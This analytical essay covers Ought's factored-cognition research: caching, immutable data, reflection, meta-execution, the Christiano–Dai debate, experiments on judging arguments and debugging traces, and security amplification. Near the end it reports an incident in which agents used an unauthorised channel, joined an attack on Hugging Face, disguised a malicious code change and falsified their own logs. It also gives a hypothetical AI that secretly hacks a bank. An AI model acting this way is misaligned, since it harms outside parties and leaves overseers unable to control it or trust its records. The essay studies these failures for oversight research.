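In July 2018, Ought's Mosaic prototype still had no automation. By the end of the year, Ought had tried caching on the lambda calculus, a small formal language in which every expression is a variable, a function or the application of one expression to another. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) reports that two short examples were enough to automate the evaluation of all future expressions. One example applied the function that returns its input unchanged to a copy of itself. The other used a function that takes two inputs and returns the first. After these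 examples, the system could raise numbers to powers, with the numbers written as functions, and run programs that loop forever. Ought confirmed that the system had learned the right procedure by displaying the saved decisions as code.

Two examples were probably enough because the correct step depends only on the form of an expression, and the examples cover all three forms. Ordinary questions are less regular. "Is ice hot?" and "Would ice burn my hand?" require much the same work, but a cache that needs an exact match can't reuse the answer to one for the other. Ought suggested using machine learning to recognise when two questions probably mean the same thing. That would save more calls, but the system could then reuse an answer when the difference in wording matters.

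The system can save whole answers as well as single decisions. Christiano sketched how agents could find the meaning of a twenty-word sentence about "undisciplined children". An agent splits the sentence into two phrases in every possible way, asks for the plausible meanings of each phrase, and then asks which combinations make sense. If other agents handle every phrase the same way, each extra word triples the number of questions about phrases, and twenty words require 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion. Christiano acknowledged that exploring every split would be exponentially slow. But twenty words contain at most 210 different phrases of consecutive words, and a system that saved its answers would ask about each one only once. It would still have to combine the meanings, which may be the harder part.

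Caching the response to every possible input would remove the need for a worker. Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes a "low bandwidth" overseer, a worker who can only see inputs from a finite set. Developers could record what she does with every input and replace her with the resulting table. A table with a hundred million entries could cover every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. At thirty seconds an entry, filling it in would take about 400 person-years of full-time work, a large job that several hundred people could finish.

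Saunders uses the table to test whether a group of such workers could do a task. Anyone who doubts that copies of the table could do it together should also doubt that the workers could. He adds that a system like this doesn't really learn to reason from people, who rely on implicit knowledge when they see a whole task. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly in small steps, and the system would learn those steps. Caching saves the most calls when workers see very little, but that is also when they can use the least of what they know.

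Caching also makes some mistakes harder to catch. A worker who doubted that 300 × 5019 was 1,505,070 could ask again and hope someone else would get it right. With a cache, she would receive the saved answer, and the two wrong replies would look like agreement. Such checks have to bypass the cache. But correcting a saved decision corrects it for every later computation that would have used it.

### The argument for data that never change

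Saved answers remain valid only if the data behind their pointers stay the same. Christiano argues that meta-execution should be purely functional, meaning that it never alters existing data and only produces new data. He has another reason for this, which is that kinds of computation differ in how much a base agent has to know to behave well. He grants that, at face value, many kinds could serve equally well, since they can all run the same algorithms.

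In a program that changes shared data, the parts depend on agreements about which part may change what, and when. A programmer can learn the agreements that apply to her program, which differ from those in other programs. But a base agent sees only a few messages and may not know what program it belongs to. Any agreement it follows has to be built in from the start, so a single agreement has to suit every computation the group will ever run.

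Suppose one worker keeps a list of three plans with the best first. A second worker sorts the list alphabetically to find duplicates. A third recommends the first plan on the list. Each acted sensibly, but the group may now recommend the worst plan because it comes first alphabetically. To prevent this, the second worker would have had to know that someone else relied on the order. With immutable messages, she would have sorted a copy instead.

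Christiano thinks people already have a good enough idea of what it means to answer a question accurately and helpfully. By default, a base agent needs only this idea, because its only job is to decide what to return. He said he saw no comparably simple approach in any other model of computation and invited readers to suggest one.

A system built like this can act in a changing world even though its data stay fixed during each run. After each input, the system saves the state that the group chose, and the next question about [red] and [blue] refers to this new state. Ought applies the same idea to conversation by putting a transcript behind a pointer and asking what message to send next. When the user answers, the system makes a longer transcript and runs the computation again.

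Ought also considers a special pointer, such as &1, to a user or a computer that changes when someone interacts with it. Workers cannot copy this pointer, and a worker who passes it to a helper loses access. Sending a message uses up the pointer and returns a new one, &2, along with the reply, so only one worker can talk to the user at a time. This allows changing state under a simple rule, that whoever holds the pointer may use it, which suggests that not every alternative to a purely functional design has to be complicated.

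### Editable workspaces as a test of the argument

Ought's persistent workspaces, where later workers can keep improving a reply, are a harder test. A workspace for "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" starts with the reply "I don't know". Workers then see it one after another and are told to either make a small improvement or pass. This instruction is nearly as simple as Christiano's, and it applies to every workspace.

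The workers also don't need to know who uses a reply, because the software tracks this. Suppose they estimate 330 million people and 0.8 cars per person, for a total of 264 million. If someone later raises 0.8 to 0.85, the software marks the parent workspace as stale, and its next worker changes the total to 280.5 million. In a purely functional system with caching, someone would ask the question again with the new figure, and the system would reuse the saved population and repeat only the multiplication. Both designs do about the same work. Ought compares the combination of persistent workspaces and repeated runs to self-adjusting computation, in which a program redoes only the parts that a change affects.

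So Christiano's argument works well against memory that anyone can overwrite, but not against edits that software tracks from one workspace to the next. Persistent workspaces also have an advantage over the functional design, where a worker can't change her reply after sending it.

They also create problems. Somebody has to decide which workspace to improve next, but no worker can, because each sees only one. Ought thinks that going through all of them repeatedly may be enough in theory, but the order could greatly affect how much work is needed. It is also less clear how to set budgets when a workspace never closes. Ought's best guess is to give each workspace a small budget at first and raise it later, marking the workspace as stale so that a worker uses the increase. Two workers who disagree about the number of cars could also keep changing the reply back and forth, because nothing in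 the instruction requires either to stop.

In meta-execution, a group may need 50 calls to decide on one edit. If someone else changes the workspace after the first 25, half the group will have considered the old version and half the new one, and the edit they agree on may suit neither version. The system can avoid this by giving the group a pointer to a fixed copy and checking that the workspace still matches it before making the edit. The outer workspaces can then be editable, even though the group needs unchanging data while it deliberates.

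## What the two methods add to recursive delegation

Reflection and meta-execution use the same workers, pointers and budgets as recursive delegation. They differ from it in what the system turns into data and when agents look at that data.

| | Recursive delegation | Reflection | Meta-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system represents as data | The question, and whatever a worker attaches to it | The tree of workspaces | The situation that calls for a decision |
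| When agents examine it | While they answer the question | After the computation has run | Before each step |
| What a base agent sees | A question, and the answers to its own sub-questions | A question about the tree, with the tree behind a pointer | "What action should we take in context #1?", with the context behind a pointer |
| What its reply does | Answers whoever asked | Tells whoever asked something about the computation | Helps to choose the step that the system then takes |

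A sceptic could object that workers can already do everything in the last two columns by delegating.

### The argument from universality

Since recursive delegation with pointers can run any algorithm, workers can act as a Turing machine. In Ought's version, the tape is a list that they can follow in both directions. Suppose it holds 1011, which is 11 in binary, and the workers have to add 1. Each worker receives one digit, a closed pointer to the digits on its left and another to the digits on its right. She is told to replace a 1 with a 0 and pass the job to the left, or to replace a 0 with a 1 and stop. She doesn't need to know that she is adding. The first worker replaces the last 1, the next replaces the 1 beside it, and the third replaces the 0, so the tape now holds 1100, or 12.

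Ought also expects that workers could easily run the evaluator from the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, at least without definitions and assignments. The evaluator is an interpreter for Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and is itself written in Scheme. Like any interpreter, it treats the program it runs as data. By the same reasoning, workers could run an interpreter for their own system of questions and answers. They would store a simulated tree as data, show each simulated workspace to a fresh worker, and save that worker's actions. This would give the simulated tree a full trace even if the real system had no reflect command.

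Workers could also get a trace more simply by agreeing to attach a record of their work to every reply. The bathtub worker would then have answered "300, with record #4", and following #4 would have led to her sub-question about litres.

Meta-execution is even easier to imitate, because "What action should we take in context #1?" is an ordinary question that any worker can send to a helper. In *What does “meta-execution without indirection” look like?*, Donovan considered how Christiano's method would work without its extra level of indirection. His best guess was that the group would start from the specific question that needs an answer, instead of the general question of what the agent should do next. If he is right, the versions with and without indirection differ only in their opening question.

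### What the argument leaves out

The argument is correct about what some group of workers could compute, but it assumes that they follow whatever instructions the computation requires, and somebody has to come up with those instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on this in a discussion published by MIRI, an AI alignment research institute. He imagined agents that start out knowing only arithmetic, run for at most one day each, and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how a system of such agents could get past this limit "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Agents who ran that machine would satisfy the universality argument, but they would understand their work no better than the three workers who added 1, and nobody would have endorsed the reasoning of the program they were running.

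The argument also doesn't account for the amount of work required. Four workers were enough to multiply 351 by 5019, but a simple Turing machine would probably need thousands of steps, each with its own worker. Imitating reflection takes less work, but the group has to write a record of every task because nobody knows beforehand which tasks will need checking. If writing the record takes each worker one of her 15 minutes, the group loses about 7 per cent of its working time. A reflect command avoids this loss because the software saves the workspaces.

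A worker's own record also contains only what she thought to write down. If she left the unit out of her reply, she could easily leave it out of her record too, whereas the software saves her sub-question about litres whether or not she thinks it matters. Universality means that workers can compute any computable function of the data they have, but it doesn't supply missing data. The worker who received 300 × 5019 could not work out from those numbers that the original question was about 351.

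Christiano gives a more serious example in *Universality and security amplification*. A group asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" The worker who gets the second question isn't told that the description is only a best guess about a real person, so she has no reason to recommend checking with the user and might even recommend stopping the user from interfering. In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Christiano recommended asking instead what the group should do given that the description is its best guess about the user's values. Recursive delegation is enough if somebody remembers to word the question that way. With reflection, the worker could also open the workspace above hers to find out where the description came from, but she would first have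 to wonder about it.

In meta-execution, the software sends every decision to a group, while in recursive delegation a worker asks for advice when she thinks she needs it. If workers ask about 95 per cent of their decisions, a task with a thousand decisions still includes fifty that one person made alone. These will tend to be the ones where she felt sure, as the top worker probably did when she divided 300 by 0.34. Reflection is only partly automatic, since the software keeps the record but a worker has to decide to use it. Designers could change this by having the system prompt a worker, after every reply, to check whether anything in the trace looks wrong.

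### When agents open every pointer

The software controls only what an agent sees first. In "Is ice hot?", the planner replied without reading any words of the question, but it could have opened every pointer down to the letters in about sixteen operations, a tiny part of its budget. It could then have read all three words and answered "No" from intuition, as anyone would. If every agent does this, meta-execution becomes ordinary execution again. M(M(H)) gives the same answers as M(H) for the same reasons, but uses extra operations to open the pointers.

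Opening everything may be the most sensible approach to an easy and harmless question, but as a general policy it removes the benefit of the indirection. Donovan asked whether delegation and pointers mainly make the group more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure against harmful inputs. If so, a group that always opens everything loses that security, though it remains capable.

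Designers could tell agents to open no more than they need, but that would again rely on habit. Or the software could enforce a limit, for example by making an agent reply or delegate once it had opened five words. The agent would then be a low-bandwidth overseer of the kind Saunders describes. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* warns that this approach requires people to solve hard problems before training begins. They have to work out how to divide tasks into very small pieces, and the result has to be both capable and corrigible (roughly, it tries to help its user and keeps the user in control). An overseer who sees the whole task can rely more on her own judgement to do this.

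### Translating a sentence that nobody sees

Limiting what agents see also makes them lose skills such as translation, an example Dai proposed. In Christiano's more general description, a person who has seen many examples of x and f(x) may be able to predict f(x) only by reading x and seeing what comes to mind.

Suppose the sentence is "Il a posé un lapin à Marie." Four workers who each see a word or two might reply "he", "has put", "a rabbit" and "to Marie". Each reply is reasonable, but together they miss the meaning, because *poser un lapin à quelqu'un* is an idiom for standing someone up. If the limit lets one worker see *posé un lapin*, she can recognise the idiom, but she still can't tell whether "He stood Marie up", "He never turned up for Marie" or "He left Marie waiting" fits best. A translator who could see the whole page would choose the one that suited the speaker and the scene,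 but she might not know why she chose it, and then asking her sub-questions wouldn't reveal the reason.

The only way Dai could see for a group like this to match the best machine translation was for the workers to carry out the machine's calculations by hand, each acting as a "human transistor". Universality guarantees that they could do this, but they would make no use of their knowledge of French. Christiano thought the group could do better by combining the meanings of short phrases, as in his sketch for the sentence about undisciplined children. That would recover the meaning of idioms, but it is less clear that it would recover the judgement that a translator can't put into words.

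### The weakened overseer

Christiano accepts this loss and describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He thinks the important question is whether enough copies of this overseer could together reach any level of ability or would get stuck. He calls the ability to do so universality too, and he later tried to make a related idea precise by defining ascription universality.

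Losing French leaves the question open, because a person's French comes from experience of the world. Someone who has never learned the language can still reason and can learn it from outside sources, and the group could do the same. Workers could search a large collection of French sentences with English translations for the ones that contain *posé un lapin*. They would find that the translations mention missed appointments but no rabbits, and the system could save this for later. Christiano accepts that outside information brings risks as well as benefits. He says his proposal does not remove this problem but may separate it from the problem of training the agent.

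Dai argues that the same loss would affect abilities the scheme needs. When he tries to help someone while keeping them in control, he forms a picture of the person, uses it to work out what their request means, and weighs the request against their values. Much of this is as hard to explain as translation. A system that learned it in small pieces would take requests too literally and often fail to notice that they were ambiguous. In one example, he asks his AI to make him some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that he would object.

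Dai also doesn't think that outside sources solve the problem. If the lower-level agents can carry out only literal instructions, it is unclear what they add to a system that learns directly from the same sources. Learning from people outside the system brings back the original choice between showing people large or small pieces of a task. A harmful input may corrupt people who see large pieces, and the system will then learn their corrupted ideas, but people who see only small pieces can't use everything they know.

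Christiano replied that the bank example showed a lack of competence. It would show a lack of corrigibility if the system had hidden the hack so that the user couldn't correct it. He thought agents could more plausibly avoid hiding a hack, because that requires them to do something wrong, not just miss something. Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility and added a note to his post. But Christiano agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities, and called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

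They also disagreed about why the system would need people. Dai asked why developers shouldn't just program a computer if the workers would only follow explicit procedures. Christiano answered that even people who see only small inputs can express far more than hand-written code can. He put more weight on amplification's ability to turn an algorithm that works but is exponentially slow into a competitive one. Dai pointed out that this would need only the algorithm, not a human overseer, and that some other method might approximate the algorithm just as well. Christiano said he would be happy to use such a method but didn't know of one.

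If the agents really do avoid hiding things, Christiano's distinction is a good reason to reject the charge that a weakened overseer would act against its user. But it does little to show that the system would be useful. Dai expected the system to refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant until it had relearned enough about people. Christiano hoped that its competence would grow with each round of amplification, and doubted that it would still be worse than people at understanding others by the time it reached human level. Dai sent his post to Stuhlmüller, hoping that Ought would run relevant experiments. He later suggested that clear results might take more amplification than a project like Ought's could manage.

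### Concepts that one agent cannot build

So far, agents have lacked knowledge because the designers limited what they could see. In a discussion of Christiano's scheme, one participant suggested that meta-execution could also help agents who are free to read more. Such an agent may have time to read one chapter of a mathematics textbook, but this won't give it the concepts it needs to solve hard problems in the subject, so it has to rely on the group to work with objects it can't reason about directly. Another participant took this to mean that the method is useful whenever a single agent can't build the necessary concepts, and the first agreed.

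For example, a theorem might apply only to objects that meet three conditions. An agent could hold the theorem behind one pointer and an object behind another, and ask three helpers to check one condition each. No helper would need to understand what the theorem was for. Christiano argues that people can divide up anything they can write down formally, and that intuition mainly helps them reach the same conclusions faster. His argument is more convincing for checking whether a theorem applies than for deciding which of a thousand theorems to try.

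A critic compared the agents to alchemists, who passed on what they learned but could develop their ideas only as far as a lifetime allowed. He expected much tighter limits on agents who had 30 minutes each. He thought a week might be enough if an agent could absorb the existing knowledge in a day or two and spend the rest of the week adding to it. Another critic feared that on a hard scientific problem each agent would spend its whole week catching up, then hand over to a successor who did the same. If catching up takes two days, each agent has five left for new work, but catching up takes longer as knowledge accumulates. Progress stops when it takes all seven days, unless the group can divide the knowledge so that no agent has to absorb all of it.

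## How well people and models find errors in records of reasoning

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment from the autumn of 2018 that tested, among other things, how hard it is to find a mistake in a stranger's unfinished work. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. Each player had ten minutes to read the notes and code that earlier players had left and add what they could, before handing over to someone who had not seen any of that work. The website checked only final answers, so a group could learn from it that its answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was.

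The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on the problem and failed to solve it. One line of their program mistakenly set a marker for a number's first digit to "False", and the error was still there when the last player finished, although every player could see all of the code. Goldhaber and Evans think the bug probably contributed to the failure, and that the program was too complicated for anyone to find it in ten minutes.

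One player later explained that the format suited self-contained jobs better than debugging. Writing a fast test for prime numbers took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem. Finding a bug often required understanding both the problem and the code, and on some problems this player needed the full ten minutes just to read what others had tried.

The groups solved only four of the 40 problems they started, but this is weak evidence against dividing up the work. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many chains may have stopped too early, since only 25 had more than five players.

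### Judging one step of an argument

In Ought's early experiments, isolated workers broke up a task and solved it. In March 2019 Ought began asking workers to judge other people's answers instead, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new design. A judge has to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but she can read at most 650 characters, so she never sees the whole review. Two experts who have read it give her different answers. One is honest and the other is trying to mislead her, though neither can misquote the review. She may ask them up to six questions. The experts give two replies to each question, and a new judge decides in the same way which one to believe.

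By October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that splitting a question among many people worked reliably. One tree of questions ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 participants, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought started looking into giving each sub-task to several people and letting them vote.

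To get more trees finished, Ought had the two experts agree on one path through the tree and concede everything else. If every judge asks six questions and the tree has four levels below the top, the tree contains 1,555 workspaces, but a single path contains only five. This method depends on experts who have read everything and know which branch to argue about. Workers who inspect their own group's trace would have no such experts to guide them, unless another part of the group could work out where to look.

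*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a simpler experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that she considered at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. She supported the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge then saw only one step of the argument. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported a sub-claim, while others assumed the sub-claims were true and decided whether the main claim followed. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

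Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claims could not tell the true ones from the false ones. When judges saw two layers of argument, the group accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims under the most favourable scoring rule, but it also accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones.

Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and other rules give worse results. On average, seven or eight people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely, so the results depend heavily on whose estimates are used.

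| Estimate that counts for each step | Estimate needed to pass | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest | 29% | 90% | 38% |
| A quarter of the way up from the lowest | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| The middle one | 75% | 60% | 25% |

The rule in the top row does best at keeping out false claims because it rejects an argument if even one judge doubts it. This suggests that a few judges noticed the faults, but that averaging would have hidden their doubts.

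Ought also examined nine false claims that the group accepted under the rule in the middle row. In eight cases, judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. There was no sub-claim that the political statement was what excited the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because she could reply only with quotations and the problem was something the argument had left out.

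Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties. The evidence about their age was spread through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters and would not fit into a 200-character quotation. The two meanings of "fair" in the earlier example would be hard to find for the same reason.

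The experiment is also limited because Ought's own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and some participants judged several steps of the same argument. Ought hoped that longer arguments would produce more accurate verdicts, but its results don't show whether two layers were significantly better than one.

### Developers who could open every step

Ought later had language models carry out the small steps and had its developers look for the errors. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reports how well this worked. A developer writes a simple program that makes several calls to a model, and runs it on examples whose answers she knows. She finds the step that failed, changes it and runs the program again. Ought's debugging tool, ICE, displays runs with hundreds or thousands of model calls as an expandable tree.

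One task, mentioned earlier, was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The original program picked the paragraph of the trial's paper that seemed most relevant and gave it to a language model, which answered correctly for 71 per cent of 48 trials. The developers examined the 14 failures. All 14 trials had used a placebo, and the program had missed the passage that stated this most clearly in each paper.

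The developers then tried two repairs at once. In the first, the program listed the groups in each trial and asked whether any had received a placebo. In the second, it asked the placebo question about every paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent. When the developers read the new traces, they found that almost all of the improvement came from the second repair, though someone who saw only the final score could easily have credited both. The check on groups never returned a firm yes, because whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also reported that the patients might have known which group they were in.

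The developers also wrote a program that decided whether there was a placebo just by searching for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", and it got 94 per cent right. The improved program did little better on that question, but it was much better at describing the placebo, with 65 per cent of 20 descriptions correct compared with 10 per cent for the keyword search.

In another task, the program had to report how well patients in each group had kept to their treatment. To find out how much the choice of passages mattered, the developers supplied the correct passages by hand and left the rest of the program unchanged. Accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent, so poor selection explained about half of the errors. The rest came from the step that wrote the answers. The developers tried several repairs.

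| Version of the program | Correct answers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Better selection of passages | 61% |
| Better selection, then a second pass to remove passages | 54% |
| Better selection, with surrounding context added to each passage | 54% |
| Better selection, with worked examples for the step that writes the answer | 70% |

The added context confused the model, and most passages about adherence already made sense without it. Adding it was still a reasonable idea, since some passages were unclear when the model read them alone. The developers had a good idea of where the errors were before they tried any of this, but they had to run each version to find out whether it fixed them.

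The best version also did better than the original program on a subject the developers had not designed it for. It correctly answered 69 out of 100 questions about papers on language processing, while the original answered 38.

These developers could open any step. They could also check the program's answers against correct ones, which workers in an amplified agent usually couldn't do. Reppert and colleagues expected language models to eventually take over the diagnosis and do it while a task was still running, which would be close to reflection.

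### Models that look for the step that failed

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) tested whether language models could do this kind of diagnosis. Its dataset, Who&When, contains records of failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together, and identifies the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. Of the three automated methods tested, the best at naming the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the best at naming the step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Knowing the right agent would narrow a developer's search, but she could not rely on a method to find the step.

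Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *TRAIL*, using 148 long traces in which people had marked and classified the errors. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent. The researchers point out that these traces are harder to debug than ordinary software because they mix a model's reasoning with the output of outside tools. An agent's mistake may come from its own reasoning or from an incorrect search result.

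Both sets of scores come from models that newer ones have overtaken, so they are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. They are more useful as evidence about why the task is difficult. The models that Deshpande and colleagues tested could take in very long texts, so they were not limited to one workspace at a time. They still missed most of the errors, so seeing only small pieces cannot be the whole explanation.

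*TraceSIR* (2026) describes a more recent system in which three language-model agents divide the work of shortening a trace into a standard format, looking for the causes of a failure, and writing a report. The system can also combine findings from several runs. Its developers found that the reports were of high quality, but this doesn't measure how often a report names the right step. They also warn that a very large collection of traces may need further layers of summary.

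An agent that shortens a trace has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what went wrong. In the bathtub problem, the decisive detail was the word "litres" in a helper's sub-question. A summary that kept only each worker's question and reply would have lost it.

### Reading a long record in pieces

Another approach keeps the whole record but never shows it to a model all at once. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes storing a long input as a variable in a program. The model can then write code to search the variable or split it up, and can call itself on selected parts. The variable serves much the same purpose as a pointer in Ought's system.

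This might help with debugging. Suppose a trace contains 3,000 workspaces of 500 words each, or 1.5 million words. A few lines of code could list every question that appears more than once, which would expose a circle like the one between A, B and C without a model reading anything. Checking units would take more work. The model could call itself once for each workspace to ask what unit the reply was in, then look for places where a worker had combined different units.

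Changes in a word's meaning would still be hard to find. Code could pick out every workspace that contains the word "fair", but only after the model had identified "fair" as a word to check.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a design that is closer to recursive delegation. When a model meets a sub-problem, it opens a new frame, solves the sub-problem there, and returns only the answer to the frame above. The model can read only its current frame, so a frame is much like one of Ought's workspaces. A developer could inspect the complete text of all the frames, but the model would need something like Ought's reflect command to do so.

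Designs like these make it practical to use models instead of volunteers to test reading in pieces. However, success at answering questions about a long text may not carry over to debugging. A call can recognise an answer contained in the paragraph it reads, but it can't detect a mismatch between two replies if it reads only one of them.

### Repairs that a score can test

*GEPA* (2025) describes a method that uses a system's own traces to improve its prompts, the written instructions it gives to its language models. The method runs the system on some tasks and collects the traces, including the models' reasoning and the results of any tools they used. A language model reads the traces, describes what went wrong, and proposes a new prompt. GEPA then tests whether the system does better with the new prompt.

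GEPA draws on a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on every problem, rather than keeping only the prompt with the highest average score. If one prompt works best for algebra and another for geometry, both can stay in the set, and GEPA can combine their strengths.

GEPA outscored MIPROv2, then the leading method for improving prompts, by more than 10 per cent overall, with a 12 per cent gain in accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. It also learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that had 24,000 attempts to learn from. GRPO adjusts a model according to the scores its attempts receive, whereas GEPA also uses a trace of what happened in each attempt. The comparison suggests that traces contain useful information about how to improve.

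A higher score doesn't show that GEPA's diagnoses are correct. The model might attribute a wrong answer to careless arithmetic and add an instruction to check every calculation, when the system had actually misread the question. If the instruction happens to make the system read the question again, the score goes up and GEPA keeps the new prompt. The method also improves later runs rather than correcting the answer that revealed the problem.

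### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Researchers who investigate a real incident may have no list of correct answers and no score. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in a security test. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to establish what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

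They had about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and full chain of thought from one agent's run, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript. Reading all of them would take about 65 years of full-time work.

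The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents, which often managed large trees of sub-agents, picked out a small number of passages for people to check. This is close to what Ought had imagined, a group of limited readers examining a computation that none of them could read in full.

This approach suited some questions well because their answers came from many small findings that are easy to add up. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They also traced assignments from agent to agent and found that 9 out of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that led back to a single coordinator.

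The agents' meaning was harder to interpret. The word "PHASEONE" appeared in messages and in the agents' reasoning, and the researchers first took it to mean a phase of a joint project. They didn't learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name. Either reading could make sense in a single message, so someone reading one message at a time would have had little reason to question the wrong one.

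The analysis agents also made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR took a while to notice some errors like these, and expects that others remain. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and often failed to emphasise the most important findings.

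Asking for a second opinion didn't always help. In one transcript, an agent disguised a malicious change to private code with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent that summarised the transcript did not make the deception clear. When the researchers had another agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents on the board had approved it. Both reviewers tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. A second opinion would have failed for a similar reason in the bathtub problem.

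The records were not entirely reliable either. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record to show a different action from the one that had taken place. The automated search for these passages missed several that the researchers knew about. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out more careful ones. Ought's version of reflection assumes a complete record that no worker can alter, but here some agents had altered their records, and many transcripts were missing a little activity for other reasons.

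METR also had to consider whether the agents it used to read the records were honest. GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the incident. The researchers did not catch it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have. They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written a clearer account, but that an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without the agents.

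### What the results imply for the bootstrapping objection

The bootstrapping objection holds that a group must already be good at combining small pieces of reasoning before it can learn from the record of its own reasoning. The evidence supports this objection best for faults that no single piece of the record contains. Ought's judges missed gaps between sub-claims, and METR's researchers misunderstood a word until they had more context. In both cases, the readers did better with questions they could answer from the material they had.

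The models in *TRAIL* could read far more than one workspace and still did badly, so they seem to have been poor at judging the reasoning itself. If so, better models could find more errors without the group becoming any better at combining small pieces, and the objection does not apply to that kind of progress.

Reppert and colleagues and the work on GEPA also show that a system can start to improve before anyone understands it well. Both groups could test each change, so a wrong diagnosis wasted some time but did little lasting damage. Suppose a method names the right step 14.2 per cent of the time, as the best one did on Who&When, and a correct diagnosis always leads to a working repair. If each attempt is independent, a group using this method will need about seven attempts on average. Without a test, the group would have to act on its first diagnosis and would change the wrong step about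 six times out of seven.

This calculation rests on assumptions that favour the group. The same model may blame the same wrong step every time, just as METR's reviewers shared a bias. Ought's developers found that even a correct diagnosis could lead to a change that made things worse. The calculation also depends on having a test, and the tasks amplification is meant for rarely have one. The workers could practise on problems with known answers and then use the same methods on harder ones. Ought's improved program carried over from medical trials to papers on language processing, but both tasks involved finding facts in a scientific paper, which is much easier than judging an economic policy.

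The objection that a group cannot begin to improve by reading its own traces therefore looks too strong, though it is more convincing as a warning that the group may not know whether a change has helped. None of these studies settles how quickly the problem grows with the size of the record. Planting faults in trees of different sizes, as proposed earlier, would measure this. The closest thing to such a test, Ought's comparison of one and two layers of argument, was inconclusive.

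## Examining an argument without being exposed to it

Most of the errors described so far were accidents, such as a missing unit or a misread word. But an input can also make an overseer judge badly. A threat can frighten her, or a clever argument can persuade her to accept something she would normally reject. In October 2016 Christiano proposed meta-execution as a defence against such inputs, because its agents can work with descriptions of an input and no single agent has to read all of it. Security amplification is his name for the general problem of using copies of an agent to build a group that is harder to attack than any one copy.

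### Why voting is not enough

This danger can arise without a hostile person. When developers train a model to win an overseer's approval, the training searches a huge range of outputs for ones she rates highly. Some may score well only because of a weakness in her judgement, and a thorough search is likely to find them. A model that learns to imitate her would probably have the same weakness.

Christiano distinguishes this from failures that happen by chance. He imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to cause destruction. Three copies of him could guard against this by voting, since two of them would have the urge on the same day only about three times in a trillion days. Voting doesn't help if a particular argument persuades him to sabotage the group, because every copy that reads the argument will react the same way.

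He measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. Each round of amplification should multiply this difficulty. If every round doubled the time an attacker needed, ten rounds would make the search about a thousand times longer. Developers would alternate these rounds with distillation to limit the computation required. The starting agent would already have to be fairly secure. The process would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, leaving any that training introduced.

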